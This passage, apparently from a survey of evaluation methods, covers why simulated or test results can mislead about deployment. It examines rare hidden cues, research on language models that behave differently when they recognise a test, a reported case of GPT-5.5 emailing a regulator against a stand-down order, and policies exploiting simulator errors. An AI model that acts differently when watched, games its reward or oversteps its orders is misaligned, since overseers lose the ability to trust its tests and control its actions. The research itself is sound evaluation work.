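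The argument assumes the best possible discriminator, but a tester has only a particular one. Its accuracy gives a lower bound on d, so it cannot show that d is small. A discriminator that guesses at random scores 50 per cent for any two environments, however different they are. The near-chance result for replayed coding sessions has the same weakness. Sampling error adds uncertainty. If a discriminator scores 55 per cent on 400 trajectories, its true accuracy could be 60 per cent, which would allow a gap of 0.20.

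The discriminator's input must also include the outcomes. If the input is only a photograph from the start of each crossing, and the two corridors look alike, the discriminator can do no better than chance, and the formula would give a gap of zero instead of −0.167. For a software agent, the record may not include the outcome at all. A mistaken order looks the same in a copied database and in a real one, but only the order in the real database causes a customer to receive the wrong goods.

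The estimate can therefore be wrong even when the policy cannot distinguish the environments. If the robot's sensors do not detect how slippery the floor is, its policy responds the same way in both corridors, but the robot still falls more often in the real one. Making a test look real to the policy can prevent a change in behaviour, but it does not correct errors in the surrogate's dynamics or rewards.

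The limit is also too coarse for rare failures. If the best accuracy is 55 per cent, a policy that fails in one in 10,000 tests could fail about one time in ten in deployment. To guarantee that the two rates differ by no more than one in 10,000, the best accuracy would have to be at most 50.005 per cent. Measuring an accuracy with a standard error of 0.005 percentage points would take about 100 million trajectories.

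A discriminator can be highly accurate even when the performance gap is small. If every simulated image carried a small logo, a discriminator could always be right, but a policy that ignored the logo might perform equally well in both environments.

### Rare cues and the limits of black-box testing

In *black-box* testing, the tester sees a policy's outputs but not its internal workings. Suppose a policy fails if and only if a certain cue is present, and the cue appears in one test in 100,000 but in a fifth of real cases. The chance that the cue appears in none of 10,000 tests is 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent. In that case, the tester would report a success rate of 100 per cent for a policy that succeeds in 80 per cent of real cases. The tester would need about 300,000 tests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the cue at least once.

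Srivastava's single-author preprint proves a set of theorems about this problem. Under its definition, a model has *latent context conditioning* if its output depends on both its input and a hidden yes-or-no variable that the model computes from that input. The variable is "yes" with probability at most ε in tests and at least δ in deployment, where δ is larger than ε. L is the difference between the model's average loss when the variable is "yes" and when it is "no", with losses between 0 and 1. The main results also assume that the model's outputs exactly match those of a safe model whenever the variable is "no", so those cases contain no warning signs.

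| Tester | Lower limit on the error, or other result | Further assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Draws m tests at random | (δL/4) · (1 − ε)ᵐ | Safe and unsafe outputs never coincide when the variable is "yes" |
| Chooses each test in light of earlier results | (εL/4) · (1 − mε) | Worst case over a family of models with randomly placed cues |
| Has limited computing power | No better than chance, even if the cue is always present in deployment | Unproven cryptographic assumptions, and secret information that the tester lacks |

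Each error in the first two rows is the expected absolute error in the estimated deployment loss, for the model on which the tester does worst.

The limit for random tests comes from comparing a safe model with an unsafe one. Their deployment losses differ by at least δL, but their test results are the same unless the cue appears, so the tester's best guess about which model it is has an error rate of at least (1 − ε)ᵐ/2. An estimate closer to the wrong model's loss is off by at least δL/2. Multiplying this by the error rate gives the limit, which is 0.045 with the numbers above and L = 1. The same comparison supports a limit twice as high, 0.09, because the best estimate equals one of the two models' losses and is off by the full difference when the guess is wrong.

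The limit for testers who adapt their tests is much weaker. In the example it is about two in a million, because the cues in this theorem are on average as rare in deployment as in the tests. The theorem therefore does not show that adaptive testing would miss a cue that is common in deployment. Srivastava acknowledges this and relies on the cryptographic result for that case.

Srivastava also considers a tester who can inspect the model with a *probe*, a program that estimates the hidden variable from the model's internal activity. According to the paper, the number of samples needed then depends on the probe's accuracy instead of on how rare the cue is. However, the correction for the probe's mistakes contains an error. For example, if the cue is present in 10 per cent of inputs, the loss is 1 with the cue and 0 without it, and the probe is right 90 per cent of the time whether or not the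 cue is present, then the true risk is 0.10. The paper's formulas give 0.012, even with unlimited data. This error does not affect the limit for random tests.

These theorems concern the worst models that fit the definitions. They do not show that any actual model has such a hidden variable, and Srivastava states that they do not imply that typical trained models behave this way. A real model might also give some warning in cases without the cue, but the main theorems assume that it does not.

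Testers can also deliberately include any cue they think of, such as snow in the tests of a self-driving car, one of Srivastava's examples. Replaying recent conversations helps with cues that nobody has thought of, because cues in users' messages then appear about as often in the tests as they did in recent use.

### Experiments that change awareness

Several experiments have tested whether language models behave differently when they recognise a test. The simplest approach is to keep the request the same and change the description of the situation. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 open models on 200 harmful requests with different framings. The models complied with 18.0 per cent of the original requests on average. Compliance fell to 13.2 per cent when the prompt said that a grader would assess the answer, and to 12.2 per cent when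 it said that the situation was real.

Telling models that the situation was a test and telling them that it was real may both have reminded them that the answer mattered. If models were only more careful when tested, describing the situation as real should have made them less careful. Calling the situation hypothetical, by contrast, raised compliance in a few models, by up to 30 percentage points. Of the 140 comparisons between a changed framing and the original, 21 were statistically significant. The effects therefore differ between models, and telling a model that a situation is real does not reproduce the conditions of real use.

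Nayan and colleagues made a more detailed comparison, testing one small reasoning model on 2,587 pairs of requests. When the request was hypothetical, outright refusals fell from 16.5 to 10.7 per cent, but compliance rose only from 11.2 to 11.4 per cent. Most of the lost refusals became ambiguous answers, so a tester who counted only refusals would see a larger safety effect than one who counted harmful answers.

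The type of test that a model mentions may matter more than whether it mentions one. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, had the open model Qwen3-32B answer 55 harmful requests 500 times each. The model refused 34.7 per cent of the time when its reasoning did not mention a test, 42.6 per cent when it mentioned a test of its abilities, and 79.8 per cent when it mentioned a test of its safety. Recognising a safety test could make the model more cautious, but reasoning that dwells on the danger could also lead to both the mention of a test and the refusal.

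Zhuang and Aranguri tried to settle this by inserting a sentence about a test into reasoning that had not mentioned one. The inserted sentences changed the refusal rate, but the paper gives contradictory accounts of which type of sentence raised it, so the experiment is evidence that such sentences can affect behaviour but not of the direction. The 55 requests were also those that had prompted the most remarks about testing, so the percentages do not describe ordinary requests.

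Researchers can also change a model's internal activity while it writes, a technique called *steering*. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) used steering to make several open models more or less aware that they were being tested, and the effect on safety varied in size and direction. In one example, a model carried out a harmful task after being steered away from test awareness, while in another, a model did so after being steered towards it. A model that thinks a request is a test may refuse in order to pass, or comply because it sees no real harm.

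*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed features inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that respond to fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. Recognising tests may have made the model look safer than it was. Alternatively, the same features may also support caution towards suspicious requests in general, so that suppressing them would make the model less safe in any setting.

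In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two effects. In each of four open models, they identified 5,000 internal units whose activity changed when the model's reasoning mentioned a test, and held that activity at its usual level. The share of answers that mentioned a test had ranged from 12.6 to 51.8 per cent across the models and test sets, and it fell to at most 1.4 per cent. In QwQ-32B, refusals also fell, including in answers that had never mentioned a test. The written mentions themselves accounted for only 4 to 10 per cent of the fall in refusals.

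About half of the fall disappeared when the researchers preserved the units' direct contribution to refusing. So, at least in this model, much of the apparent effect of awareness came from removing caution along with it. The other half could reflect unstated awareness or further overlap between awareness and caution. Studies that only suppress awareness and count refusals can't separate these causes, so they may overstate how much a model's behaviour depends on recognising a test.

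Measurements of a model's awareness that it is being tested are uncertain. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) could distinguish test questions from real chats fairly well using the internal activity of six open models. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers showed no stated awareness, and the correlation between the internal and stated measures never exceeded 0.19. A low rate of stated awareness is therefore weak evidence that a model does not distinguish tests from use.

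The internal measure can instead overstate how well a model recognises tests, because test questions often have a distinctive format. Gemma 2 9B had seemed to recognise tests, but its score fell almost to chance when Nayan and colleagues varied the format independently of the questions' purpose, which showed that it had mostly been recognising the format.

### Experiments that change realism

Testers can make the test more like real use instead of altering the model. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* does this for audits with Petri, in which one language model, the auditor, invents a situation and plays the user and the tools. In the new method, the auditor drafts several versions of each step, and a copy of the tested model criticises them and picks the one that looks most like real use.

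To measure realism, the researchers showed the tested model one audit and one real conversation and asked which was more realistic. A model that could not tell them apart would pick the audit half the time. The researchers also had other language models score how concerning the tested model's behaviour was across 149 scenarios.

| Tested model | Audit judged more realistic, before | After | Concerning behaviour |
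|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |

Stated awareness fell for all four models, although GPT-5.5's was already so low that the change is unclear. Even with the most convincing audits, Sonnet 4.6 picked out the real conversation 74 per cent of the time, so the indistinguishability argument gives no useful limit here.

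The increases in concerning behaviour fit the idea that models had behaved better in the earlier audits because they recognised them. But the method also made the audits longer, less blatant and more gradual. Sonnet 4.6 often received an openly harmful request in the old audits and refused it, whereas in the new ones it more often went along with harm that was part of routine work, sometimes after identifying the problem in its reasoning. A subtle request may be harder to refuse whether or not the model suspects a test.

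GPT-5.5's lower score in the more realistic audits is also difficult to interpret. Much of its concerning behaviour in the old audits consisted of drastic steps that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. It took them when it had clear evidence of wrongdoing, had been ordered to stand down and had nobody else to turn to. The more realistic audits did not produce that combination, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns through the normal channels instead. The lower score therefore reflects different situations, not necessarily a different response to being tested.

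The audits also followed their instructions less closely after the change, especially for GPT-5.5, where the audits' score for following instructions fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the scenarios that stayed on topic, realism still improved and GPT-5.5's concerning behaviour still fell. Drift is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, but an audit can stay on topic and still become subtler. A cleaner experiment would keep the task and the pressure on the model constant and change only the cues that reveal the test.

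A second method in the same paper comes closer to this by placing the tested model inside the actual software that coding agents use, such as Claude Code. On a set of coding scenarios, the share of audits that Sonnet 4.6 judged more realistic than a real conversation rose from 9 to 21 per cent. Concerning behaviour changed only slightly for most of the models. Stated awareness stayed about the same for all of them, so the result provides little evidence about how awareness affects behaviour.

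Some cues may be impossible to remove because they are part of the task. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes evaluation awareness caused by an unrealistic environment from awareness caused by the task. Many of the risks UK AISI tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that nobody is likely to give current models, so a model could reasonably suspect a test however realistic the details are. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that, in several open models, awareness depended on how plausible the task was rather than how realistic the scenario looked.

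A model that suspects a test because of the task itself may still behave the same way in deployment. If developers later give it such tasks for real use, it may again suspect a test. Any gap in behavior depends on how much the model's suspicion differs between the two environments, and a tester cannot measure that difference until the real tasks exist.

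## Policies selected or trained on the surrogate score

A surrogate that is accurate for most policies can still give a misleading score for the one developers release, because they often choose or train that policy by its surrogate score. A policy can score highly because it is good or because the surrogate overestimates its performance, and choosing the policy with the highest score makes both more likely.

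### The best of ten scores

Suppose developers build ten versions of the corridor robot, each of which completes 70 per cent of real crossings. They run every version so often in the simulator that sampling error is negligible. The simulator's own error differs from version to version, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05, independently for each. The ten scores therefore average 0.70, as they should. But the developers release the version with the highest score, and the largest of ten independent normal errors is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The winner's score therefore averages

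0.70 + 1.54 × 0.05 = 0.777

although it completes 70 per cent of real crossings, like the other nine.

This effect is known as the *optimizer's curse* or the winner's curse. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) attributes the first name to a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler and explains the bias with Jensen's inequality. The inequality implies that the average of the highest score (0.777 here) is at least as large as the highest average score (0.70 here).

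Real candidates usually differ in quality, which makes the bias smaller relative to the spread of the scores. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for this case. Let σ be the standard deviation of the scores, h² the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and κ the average maximum of K standard normal variables. If the surrogate has no error common to all candidates, the winner's score is too high by an average of

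(1 − h²) · σ · κ

The table compares ten equally good versions with versions whose real success rates also have a standard deviation of 0.05, so that h² is 0.5.

| Number of versions | Winner's score, all equally good | Winner's score, real differences | Winner's real success rate, real differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.728 | 0.740 | 0.720 |
| 10 | 0.777 | 0.809 | 0.754 |
| 100 | 0.825 | 0.877 | 0.789 |
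| 1,000 | 0.862 | 0.929 | 0.815 |

Choosing by score is still worthwhile when the versions differ. Choosing among ten versions raises the real success rate from 0.70 to 0.754, but the improvement in the score is twice as large. Developers who know h² can correct for this by halving the winner's lead over the average score, but they need real results for several versions to learn h².

Even a single candidate can produce the bias if the developers adopt it only when it scores well. Suppose a new version is 0.05 worse than the current one and the error in the measured difference has a standard deviation of 0.05. The new version appears better about 16 per cent of the time. In those cases, the measured difference is too favourable by 0.076 on average, so the developers record an improvement of about 0.026 when performance has fallen by 0.05.

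### Why the winner needs new real trials

Rerunning the winner in the simulator removes only sampling error. If the developers had run each version just 84 times, chance alone would give the scores a standard deviation of 0.05, and new simulated runs of the winner would average 0.70. In the example, however, the errors come from the simulator itself. The same error raises the winner's score whenever it is rerun, so the score stays at 0.777.

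Knowing that the simulator is right on average does not help the developers correct the winner's score either. If they averaged the measured gaps for all ten versions, they would get about zero and make no correction, but the winner's gap averages −0.077.

New real trials solve the problem because their results do not depend on the simulator's errors. One hundred real crossings by the winner would give an unbiased estimate with a standard error of 0.046, provided the developers did not use those crossings to choose the winner. If they had chosen it using 84 real crossings per version, its success rate in those crossings would also average about 0.777.

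Evaluating the policy in a second simulator removes the selection bias to the extent that the second simulator's errors are independent of the first's. Two simulators fitted to the same data are likely to share errors. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) used a prediction model to choose a policy and then evaluated it with new models fitted to random resamples of the same data. With LASSO, a form of linear regression, the new models overestimated the policy's benefit at least as much as the original had. With gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, the bias shrank but remained large.

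The size of the effect varies between problems. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) examined rules for deciding who receives a limited treatment, using the same data to choose a rule and to estimate its value. The estimate was 23.6 per cent too high on synthetic data and 6.9 per cent too high on the IHDP data set, but 3.8 per cent too low on the Lenta data set. Other errors can therefore outweigh the selection bias, so selection may have inflated even an estimate that is too low.

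### From choosing a policy to training one

Choosing among finished policies exploits only the simulator errors that favour one of them. Training a policy to maximise the simulated score adjusts its behaviour step by step, so any simulator error that raises the score can influence what the policy learns.

Suppose the corridor robot can choose how close to the wall it drives. In the middle, the probability of a fall at each step is 0.03 in both the simulator and the real corridor. Along the wall, the real probability is 0.10, but a modelling mistake makes it zero in the simulator. A robot that drives down the middle has a success rate of 0.737 in both environments, so testing that policy would make the simulator look perfectly accurate. Training then moves the robot to the wall, where its simulated success rate is 1 and its real one is 0.90¹⁰ = 0.349.

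Researchers call this *model exploitation* or simulator exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines two environments as exploitable if some policy has a higher value than another in one environment and a lower value in the other. Its main theorem assumes finite sets of states and actions, and a set of policies that includes every small variation of at least one policy. Under these assumptions, two environments are exploitable unless they rank all the policies in the set identically or one of them gives every policy in the set the same value.

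The reasoning is geometric and starts from the small changes to a policy that raise its value in each environment. If some change raises the value in the simulator and lowers it in deployment, the two environments rank the policies before and after the change in opposite orders. If no policy has such a change, the two values rise and fall together everywhere, and the paper proves that the rankings are then identical.

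The theorem doesn't show that a training algorithm will find the pair. It also doesn't limit the size of the reversal, which may be too small to matter. The paper therefore also considers reversals larger than ε, where one policy is better by more than ε in the simulator and worse by more than ε in deployment. The two policies' errors then add up to more than 2ε, so at least one of them exceeds ε. If every policy's error is at most ε, no reversal this large can occur.

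A small error per step is a useful safeguard against reversals in short tasks but gives almost no protection in long ones. Suppose the misplaced probability is 0.02 per step and rewards are at most 1 per step. Under the tight bound of Lobel and Parr, no reversal can exceed 1.5 when γ is 0.9 and the highest possible value is 10. When γ is 0.99 and the highest possible value is 100, the limit is 66.

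### Agents that slid along walls

In a well-known early case, *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong et al., 2019) tested nine robot navigation policies in Habitat, a simulator of building interiors, and on a LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot. The policies had to reach given points in a room with cardboard obstacles. The team scanned the room in 3D so that the simulated trials could use the same layouts and starting points as the real ones. The 405 real trials took about 40 hours.

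With settings close to those of a 2019 competition, almost all the policies succeeded nearly every time in the Habitat simulator, but their real success rates varied widely, and the correlation between simulated and real success was 0.18. Part of the explanation was that a simulated agent slid along a wall after hitting it, whereas the real robot stops when its bumper touches a wall. Habitat also measured each step as a straight line from its start to its end, even if that line passed through an obstacle. Policies learned to use these shortcuts, and some of their measured paths were shorter than the shortest possible route.

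Kadian and colleagues turned sliding off and tried different amounts of random error in the robot's movements. The correlation for success rose to 0.844. For a score that also rewards short paths, the correlation rose from 0.603 to 0.875, and the number of policy pairs ranked in the wrong order fell from nine to five out of 36.

The next table uses the published results to compare the average path-weighted scores of three policies trained with sliding and six trained without it.

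| Sliding during training | Real robot | Simulator with sliding | Simulator without sliding |
|---|---|---|---|
| On (3 policies) | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Off (6 policies) | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.50 |

The simulator with sliding overestimated the performance of the policies trained in it by 0.16, and that of the others by 0.08. Without sliding, it slightly underestimated both groups. These results fit the idea that the first group learned to exploit sliding, although the groups are small and also differ in the movement errors used in training. Kadian and colleagues write that such policies fail disastrously in the real world. In this room, however, the group trained with sliding did no worse on the real robot, so the clearest effect of that training was on the simulated scores.

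The improved correlation of 0.844 is itself a selected score, because the team tried 22 combinations of settings and kept the one with the highest correlation for the same nine policies. With only nine policies, the approximate 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 0.97, even before allowing for this selection. But the improvement is unlikely to be pure luck, because the main change was to disable sliding, and real robots do not slide along walls. A follow-up, *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020), also disabled sliding to stop agents from exploiting it.

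### Exploiting learned simulators

An engineer can't correct a learned simulator's errors by switching off a single setting. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how training a policy in a world model reinforces the movements that lead to hallucinated successes. As the policy changes, it also moves away from the behaviour in the world model's training data, where the predictions were most reliable.

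Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, documents an extreme case. The simulator was a neural network for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, and the policies were tested in a separate physics model that stood in for the real robot. A policy trained in the published version of the network had a simulated return of 2.07 and fell in 10 per cent of the test episodes. Policies trained in three rebuilt versions had higher simulated returns, of 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79, but fell in every test episode, so a developer who picked the policy with the highest simulated return would have picked one that fell every time.

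The rebuilt networks were trained on part of a 10,000-step recording in which the robot never fell. At most 0.2 per cent of the episodes they simulated ended in a fall, so training did little to teach the policies to avoid falling. The failed policies also moved far outside the recorded behaviour. By Singh's measure, their states and commands were 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the training data as those of a policy known to walk. The ratio was 1.9 for the policy trained in the published network.

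More accurate prediction did not prevent the failures. Singh adjusted the published network with data from the physics model and tested 18 of the resulting copies. All 18 predicted a walking policy's movements one and eight steps ahead better than the original did, but policies trained in 13 of them failed. The network's accuracy for a policy that already walks was therefore a poor guide to what a new policy would learn in it. A single researcher obtained these results on one type of robot, without testing on hardware, and all 18 copies came from the same network.

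*WoVR+* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.97 between success rates in a world model and on a real robot, over six combinations of task and policy. The team measured this on finished policies, before training any policy in the world model. The correlation is evidence about those policies, but further training could still produce one that the world model scores wrongly.

One remedy is to update the simulator as the policy changes. Jiang and colleagues trained their world model on 1,500 recorded runs of the original policy. They improved the policy in the world model, then refined the model with 1,000 runs of the new policy. They also started many imagined runs close to critical moments, which leaves less time for errors to build up. In the version that began with one demonstration per task, the average success rate in the LIBERO tasks rose from 40.5 to 69.5 per cent. An earlier method with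 the same number of runs but a fixed world model reached 50.9 per cent. The two methods also used different video models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the update.

*HaWMPO* (2026) instead reduces the influence of imagined runs that look unreliable. When every world model was trained only once, it reached 63.7 per cent on three groups of LIBERO tasks, compared with 60.9 per cent for a version of WoVR. Dann and colleagues fit the simulator to the policies that expose its largest errors, for a similar purpose. All these methods can produce better policies, but a developer still needs new deployment trials to find out how good the final policy is.

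### Training a policy that is easy to evaluate

The influence of training on the gap can also be useful. Deshmukh and colleagues propose *evaluation-aware reinforcement learning*, in which the training algorithm rewards a policy both for performing well and for having a value that a short test can predict. Let V(s) be the policy's value in deployment from starting state s, and V̂(s) the value that an evaluator predicts from runs in the surrogate. The algorithm looks for the policy that maximises the average over starting states of

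V(s) − β · (V(s) − V̂(s))²

where β sets the importance of accurate evaluation. Training on the surrogate score alone would reward a high V̂, whether or not it was correct. Here a prediction that is too high costs as much as one that is equally far too low.

If the evaluator is fixed, greater accuracy can come at the expense of performance. Write J for a policy's average value in deployment and E for its average squared evaluation error. Let policy 1 be the best choice for β₁ and policy 2 the best for a larger β₂. Then

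J₁ − β₁E₁ ≥ J₂ − β₁E₂

J₂ − β₂E₂ ≥ J₁ − β₂E₁

Adding the two lines and cancelling J₁ and J₂ gives (β₂ − β₁)(E₁ − E₂) ≥ 0, so E₂ cannot be larger than E₁. The first line then gives J₁ − J₂ ≥ β₁(E₁ − E₂) ≥ 0, so J₂ cannot be larger than J₁. Raising β therefore never increases the error and never improves performance, if training finds the best policy each time.

The corridor provides an extreme example. If the evaluator reports the original simulator's success rate, it predicts 0.904 for the robot that always moves forward. The real value is 0.737, so the squared error is 0.028. A robot that waits at the entrance forever has a value of zero in both environments, so its error is zero. When β is above about 26, the objective ranks the waiting robot above the one that moves forward.

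Deshmukh and colleagues reduce this conflict by training the evaluator together with the policy. The evaluator is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. It takes the starting states and total rewards of a few surrogate runs, along with a deployment state, and predicts the value of that deployment state. At first, the policy trains in the ordinary way while the algorithm records its surrogate and deployment results. The evaluator learns from these records to predict deployment returns. Then the algorithm updates the policy and the evaluator in turn, using records from the most recent versions of the policy.

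In three simple video games, a higher β reduced both the error and the returns when the evaluator was fixed, as expected from the proof. When the evaluator kept learning, the returns stayed close to those of ordinary training and the error was generally low.

The researchers also compared two complete procedures for training and evaluating a policy. The first trained a policy in the ordinary way and estimated its value by applying off-policy methods to the data logged during training. The second used evaluation-aware training and its own evaluator. The table gives the average absolute error in the predicted values for three simulated robots.

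| Task | Best off-policy method | Evaluation-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 5.28 | 4.18 |
| Reacher | 35.30 | 13.90 |
| Ant (a four-legged robot) | 15.80 | 16.47 |

The policies earned about the same returns as ordinary ones, except on the half-cheetah, where they earned 5 per cent more. On Ant, the doubly robust estimator was slightly more accurate, but the standard errors of about 6 are much larger than the difference.

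These tests used the same dynamics in the surrogate and in deployment. A further experiment instead used the open field described earlier as the surrogate for a square with obstacles. The policy made only four surrogate runs of three steps each per update. Averaged over 30 repetitions, the evaluator's error was 1.65, compared with 1.97 for the best off-policy method on the same policy. The evaluation-aware policy had a return of −4.78, compared with −4.61 for ordinary training, a difference well within the uncertainty.

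The advantage in accuracy is also uncertain. The standard errors are 0.18 and 0.07, so if the two estimates are independent, the difference of 0.32 is about 1.7 standard errors. An error of 1.65 is about a third of the return.

It is also unclear how much the policy contributed. Switching from the ordinary policy to the evaluation-aware one reduced the same off-policy method's error only slightly, from 2.11 to 1.97, and made another off-policy method slightly less accurate. Most of the improvement may therefore come from the learned evaluator, but for this task Deshmukh and colleagues do not report how well that evaluator would predict the value of an ordinary policy.

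A related method designs a policy so that a later test can confirm its benefit. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) balances a policy's expected value against its expected z-score, the estimated improvement over the current policy divided by its standard error. An improvement of 0.06 with a standard error of 0.02 has a z-score of 3 and would be convincing, while a larger improvement of 0.10 with a standard error of 0.08 has a z-score of only 1.25 and could easily be due to chance.

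### What the evaluator needs from deployment

Each update in the navigation experiment used 12 steps in the surrogate and 1,600 in the deployment environment, and the whole experiment used 1.6 million deployment steps. The algorithm needed deployment returns to train the evaluator and to calculate the penalty for the evaluator's errors. A team that uses a surrogate because real trials are dangerous or expensive could not use the method in this form.

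A team with that much access could run the finished policy in deployment and average the results. Deshmukh and colleagues did not include this ordinary on-policy estimate in their comparison. Episodes in the navigation task lasted at most 50 steps, so the deployment steps in one update were enough for at least 32 complete runs. Even if the returns of single runs had a standard deviation of 5, the average of 32 would have a standard error of 0.9. This is not directly comparable with the evaluator's error of 1.65, which is for predictions for individual states, but it suggests that the on-policy estimate could have been a strong baseline.

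The evaluator would be more useful if deployment runs were available during training but scarce afterwards. For example, a team might train a robot in its own building and later want to check a modified version without interrupting work there. A few short surrogate runs could then replace many real ones, as long as the modified policy resembles the policies the evaluator learned from.

This use also assumes that deployment conditions stay the same. Suppose the evaluator has learned to predict the corridor robot's real success rate of 0.737, and someone then waxes the floor, which raises the chance of a fall from 0.03 to 0.05 per step. The real success rate drops to 0.95¹⁰ = 0.599. Neither the policy nor the surrogate has changed, so the surrogate runs look the same and the evaluator still predicts 0.737. Detecting the error requires new results from the waxed corridor.
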